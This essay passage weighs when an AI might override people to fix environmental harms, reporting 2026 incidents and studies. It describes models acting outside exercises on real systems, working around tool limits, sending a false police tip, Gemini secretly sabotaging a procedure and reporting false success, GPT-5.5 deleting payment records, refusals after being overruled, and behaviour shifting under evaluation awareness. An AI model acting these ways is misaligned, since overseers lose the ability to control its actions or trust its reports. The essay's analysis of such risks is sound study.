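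A defender of correction can reply that leaving things alone is also dangerous. If the alternative is the permanent loss of a river's fish, *B* is large too, and the AI needs less certainty. This is a fair point, and a rule of never acting on uncertain knowledge would be foolish. But the AI usually has options between demolishing every dam and doing nothing. At 86% certainty, demolishing them all at once would lose $400 million on average. If the AI could first open the gates of one dam for a few years, at a cost of $100 million, and learn for certain whether it was right, the plan would gain $760 million on average.

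The rule also counts only consequences. It does not give the AI authority to act, and it treats a family that agrees to leave its flooded farm the same as one that refuses.

### When one mistake is everybody's mistake

Suppose each of 200 countries chooses its own river policy and has a 10% chance of choosing disastrously. About 20 will choose disastrously. If their mistakes are independent, the chance of more than 40 disasters is less than one in 100,000. Now suppose a single AI, equally reliable, chooses for all of them. The average number of disasters is still 20, but there is now a 90% chance of none and a 10% chance of 200.

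These would be equally bad only if each disaster did the same harm however many there were. A country whose harvest fails can buy grain from its neighbours and look at them to find out what it did wrong. When every country makes the same mistake at once, nobody has spare grain and there is no better-run country to learn from. So the harm from a mistake, *H*, is higher for a worldwide corrector, and it needs a higher *p* than a national one before it acts.

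Governments copy one another's bad ideas too, so their mistakes are never completely independent. Splitting the work among several AIs would restore some variety, but much less if they were copies of one model or had been trained on the same data.

### What present systems have done

AI systems have already acted on false beliefs in ways that affected strangers. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that several of its Claude models had attacked real organisations' computer systems during security exercises. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but someone had connected it to the real internet by mistake.

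A false belief may explain only part of this behaviour. When Anthropic edited the record of one exercise to make it clearer that the setting was real, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, though it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. Anthropic called the models' behaviour misaligned but narrow, because the models kept to the exercises they had been set, sometimes tried to stop and never hid the evidence.

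In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described some milder cases. Claude had run commands on an outside server, accessed data that was restricted or cost money, got around the limits of one of its own tools, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

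In July, a test required Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it used a form to send in a false tip, saying that it might have information about a killing and recalled seeing someone in the area. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the site marked the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators.

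Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks Claude was producing example content for its task, rather than trying to help solve a murder or deceive the police, though the company says its view may change. The tip is therefore weak evidence about whether AIs have good intentions. It is more useful as a warning about how long mistakes can last, because Anthropic did not discover it until 28 September, ten weeks after Claude sent it. People can undo a mistake only once they notice it, so a low value of *H* depends on good monitoring as well as on reversible actions.

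Anthropic calls most of the behaviour "persistence", meaning that when Claude could not complete a task as given, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The same habit would be alarming in an environmental corrector, which would meet restrictions everywhere, including property rights, court orders and people who refuse. The company switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring works, and acknowledged that training alone does not yet prevent such behaviour.

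### What developers tell their models

The leading developers do not want their models to correct people on their own initiative. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to behave like a conscientious objector. It may disagree and refuse to take part, but should not lie to the people it works for or sabotage their work. The reason, which is close to the rule about *p* and *H*, is that people cannot yet check an AI's motives well enough to let it act against them, even for a good cause. In 2025 OpenAI added to its equivalent document, the Model Spec, that its models should not take on extra goals of their own, including acting as enforcers of law or morality.

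*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) quotes an OpenAI rule that the assistant should try to prevent imminent real-world harm without overstepping, judging the situation or prescribing a solution. This rule fits a person who has collapsed in the street much better than a person booking a flight.

Ahmed and colleagues also tested whether models follow their developers' rules. They turned each rule into 20 test prompts, collected replies from 16 models from six companies, and had language models judge the replies. When each company's own model was the judge, the rate of compliance with that company's rules was 82% for Anthropic, 76% for OpenAI and 64% for Google. The models are now old, and the Anthropic rules were from 2023. A judge from the same company may also overlook faults it shares with the model being tested, although averaging the scores from three companies' judges gave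 similar results.

Most models scored badly on preventing imminent harm because the rule called for disclaimers and generic advice. The judges failed some of them for explaining how to perform CPR, even though this served the rule's purpose. If a company has trouble writing a rule for when a chatbot should help with a cardiac arrest, a government would have at least as much trouble writing one for when an AI may overrule a fishing village.

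*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers from universities and from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argues that AI should do more than avoid harm and should support "human and ecological flourishing". The researchers warn that this could turn into paternalism if a system pushed people towards a narrow set of values and described this as kindness. As a safeguard, they propose that users and communities decide what the system aims for. A person may choose an assistant that simply obeys, or one that holds her to her long-term goals. The second may resist what she asks for today because she has authorised it to. They contrast this "consented guidance" with "technocratic imposition", in which somebody else defines or enforces the goals.

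This is a good answer for people who want help with weakness of will. Its implications are less clear for a traveller who has thought about the climate and still wants to fly. An assistant that follows her goals will book the flight, though the people harmed by the warming had no say in those goals. Giving communities a say helps if the community includes those people, but with greenhouse gases it would have to include nearly everyone, some of them not yet born.

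### How often models override people

*HumanAgencyBench*, a 2025 test by Benjamin Sturgeon and colleagues, measured, among other things, whether AI assistants leave important decisions to users and avoid manipulating their values. The assistants' support for users' agency was low to moderate. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding manipulation of users' values.

That test was about conversation. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) studied models that could take actions, using simulations designed to bring out bad behaviour. In one, a model works as a research agent at an AI company. Its team plans to remove another model's internal representations of its own states. The agent has objected that this would leave the other model unable to withdraw its consent, and the project leader has overruled the objection.

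Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs, and did so secretly in 11. In one, it made the procedure ineffective and reported a success. When the leader asked direct questions, it admitted that it had "prioritized my own assessment of the experiment's safety and validity". The other eleven models almost never acted in secret, but each openly blocked or changed the work without permission in 2 to 13 of its 20 runs.

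The secret runs come closest of all this evidence to benevolent correction, because a system overrode people for an end it apparently thought good and hid what it had done from them. The rates are weak evidence of how often this would happen in real work, since Lynch and colleagues were searching for failures and tailored the scenario to some of the models. But a defender of correction cannot assume that a model with moral concerns will pursue them openly.

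The opposite failure, too much obedience, appeared in another simulation. A founder who was closing his company asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to tell investors how much money was left. The model sent all 11 of them a figure that the company's lawyer hadn't approved. It then drafted a reply to a suspicious investor that left out a $35,000 payment to the founder, and deleted the payment from the records at his request. It refused only when he asked it to rewrite the board's minutes. In other runs of the same simulation, the model wasn't obedient enough. It refused to send the notice at all, or warned the investors behind the founder's back after he had told it to stop.

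Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. Gemini said it might be in a test in 12 of its 20 runs, though it secretly sabotaged the work at about the same rate in the other eight. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that awareness of being tested shaped a real choice by the model in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2. The author complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of whether this makes the model look better or worse than it is.

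This weakens the most natural way to build trust, which is to give an AI small responsibilities and add larger ones as it does well. A good record of managing one river is good evidence that an AI understands rivers but weaker evidence of its goals, because an AI that wanted power over every river would also have reason to manage the first one perfectly.

### Who would be in control

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, in which they wrote that they would sooner give up on superintelligence than let people lose control of the future by building it. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they also want companies to have safeguards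 in place before each step up. Earlier that month, Altman had called handing control to AI a "terrible idea", according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026).

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes OpenAI as saying that even a perfectly aligned AI may be beyond our control if it is vastly beyond our understanding. This directly conflicts with Bentham's Bulldog, who would hand over power to such an AI precisely because it understood more than we do. A company's promise does not prove that it will give up a profitable product, and a public commitment is useful mainly because other people can hold the company to it.

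"Human control" also does not specify which humans are in control. If one company perfectly controlled a superintelligence, humans would still be in control, but almost everyone would be at that company's mercy. Altman and Brockman say that competition helps prevent such a concentration of power. Laukkonen and colleagues would go further and give many separate bodies oversight of AI.

Capture is hard to prevent because the obvious protections against it conflict with the protections against bad goals. If the AI that manages the rivers does whatever its owner says, the turbine company can misuse it. If it refuses orders it thinks are wrong, the company has less power over it, but everyone must rely on its judgement of what is wrong. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) describes a simulation in which Claude found that a new Anthropic model had apparently failed a safety test. A fictional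 version of Anthropic's chief executive told Claude to drop the matter, but Claude helped an employee to blow the whistle. Many people would want an AI to do that, but the lead researcher thought the result exposed serious gaps in control and accountability.

### An AI that always does as it is told

An obedient AI could do great harm, which people who worry about a rebellious one can forget. Humans were in control while they crossed seven of the nine planetary boundaries. An AI that always deferred would find oil for an oil company, design its advertising and write to legislators on its behalf, all more cheaply than people can. It would obey a dictator as readily as a parliament. In the past, terrible orders were harder to carry out because some people obeyed reluctantly and others refused. Perfectly obedient machines would remove that obstacle.

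Most of this worry supports letting AIs refuse, which takes much less trust than letting them override. Suppose a minister asks an AI to design a coal plant and it declines. If declining was a mistake, she loses a few weeks and can hire engineers, so *H* is small and the AI doesn't need to be very sure it is right. If it instead secretly altered her plans so that the plant never worked, a mistake could leave a city without power, and nobody would know why.

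An AI's refusal to help is mild only while people can get that help elsewhere. If an AI ran the whole grid and the last human operators had retired, it could prevent the minister from using coal by declining to connect the plant. She could argue with it, but she would have no one else to run the grid.
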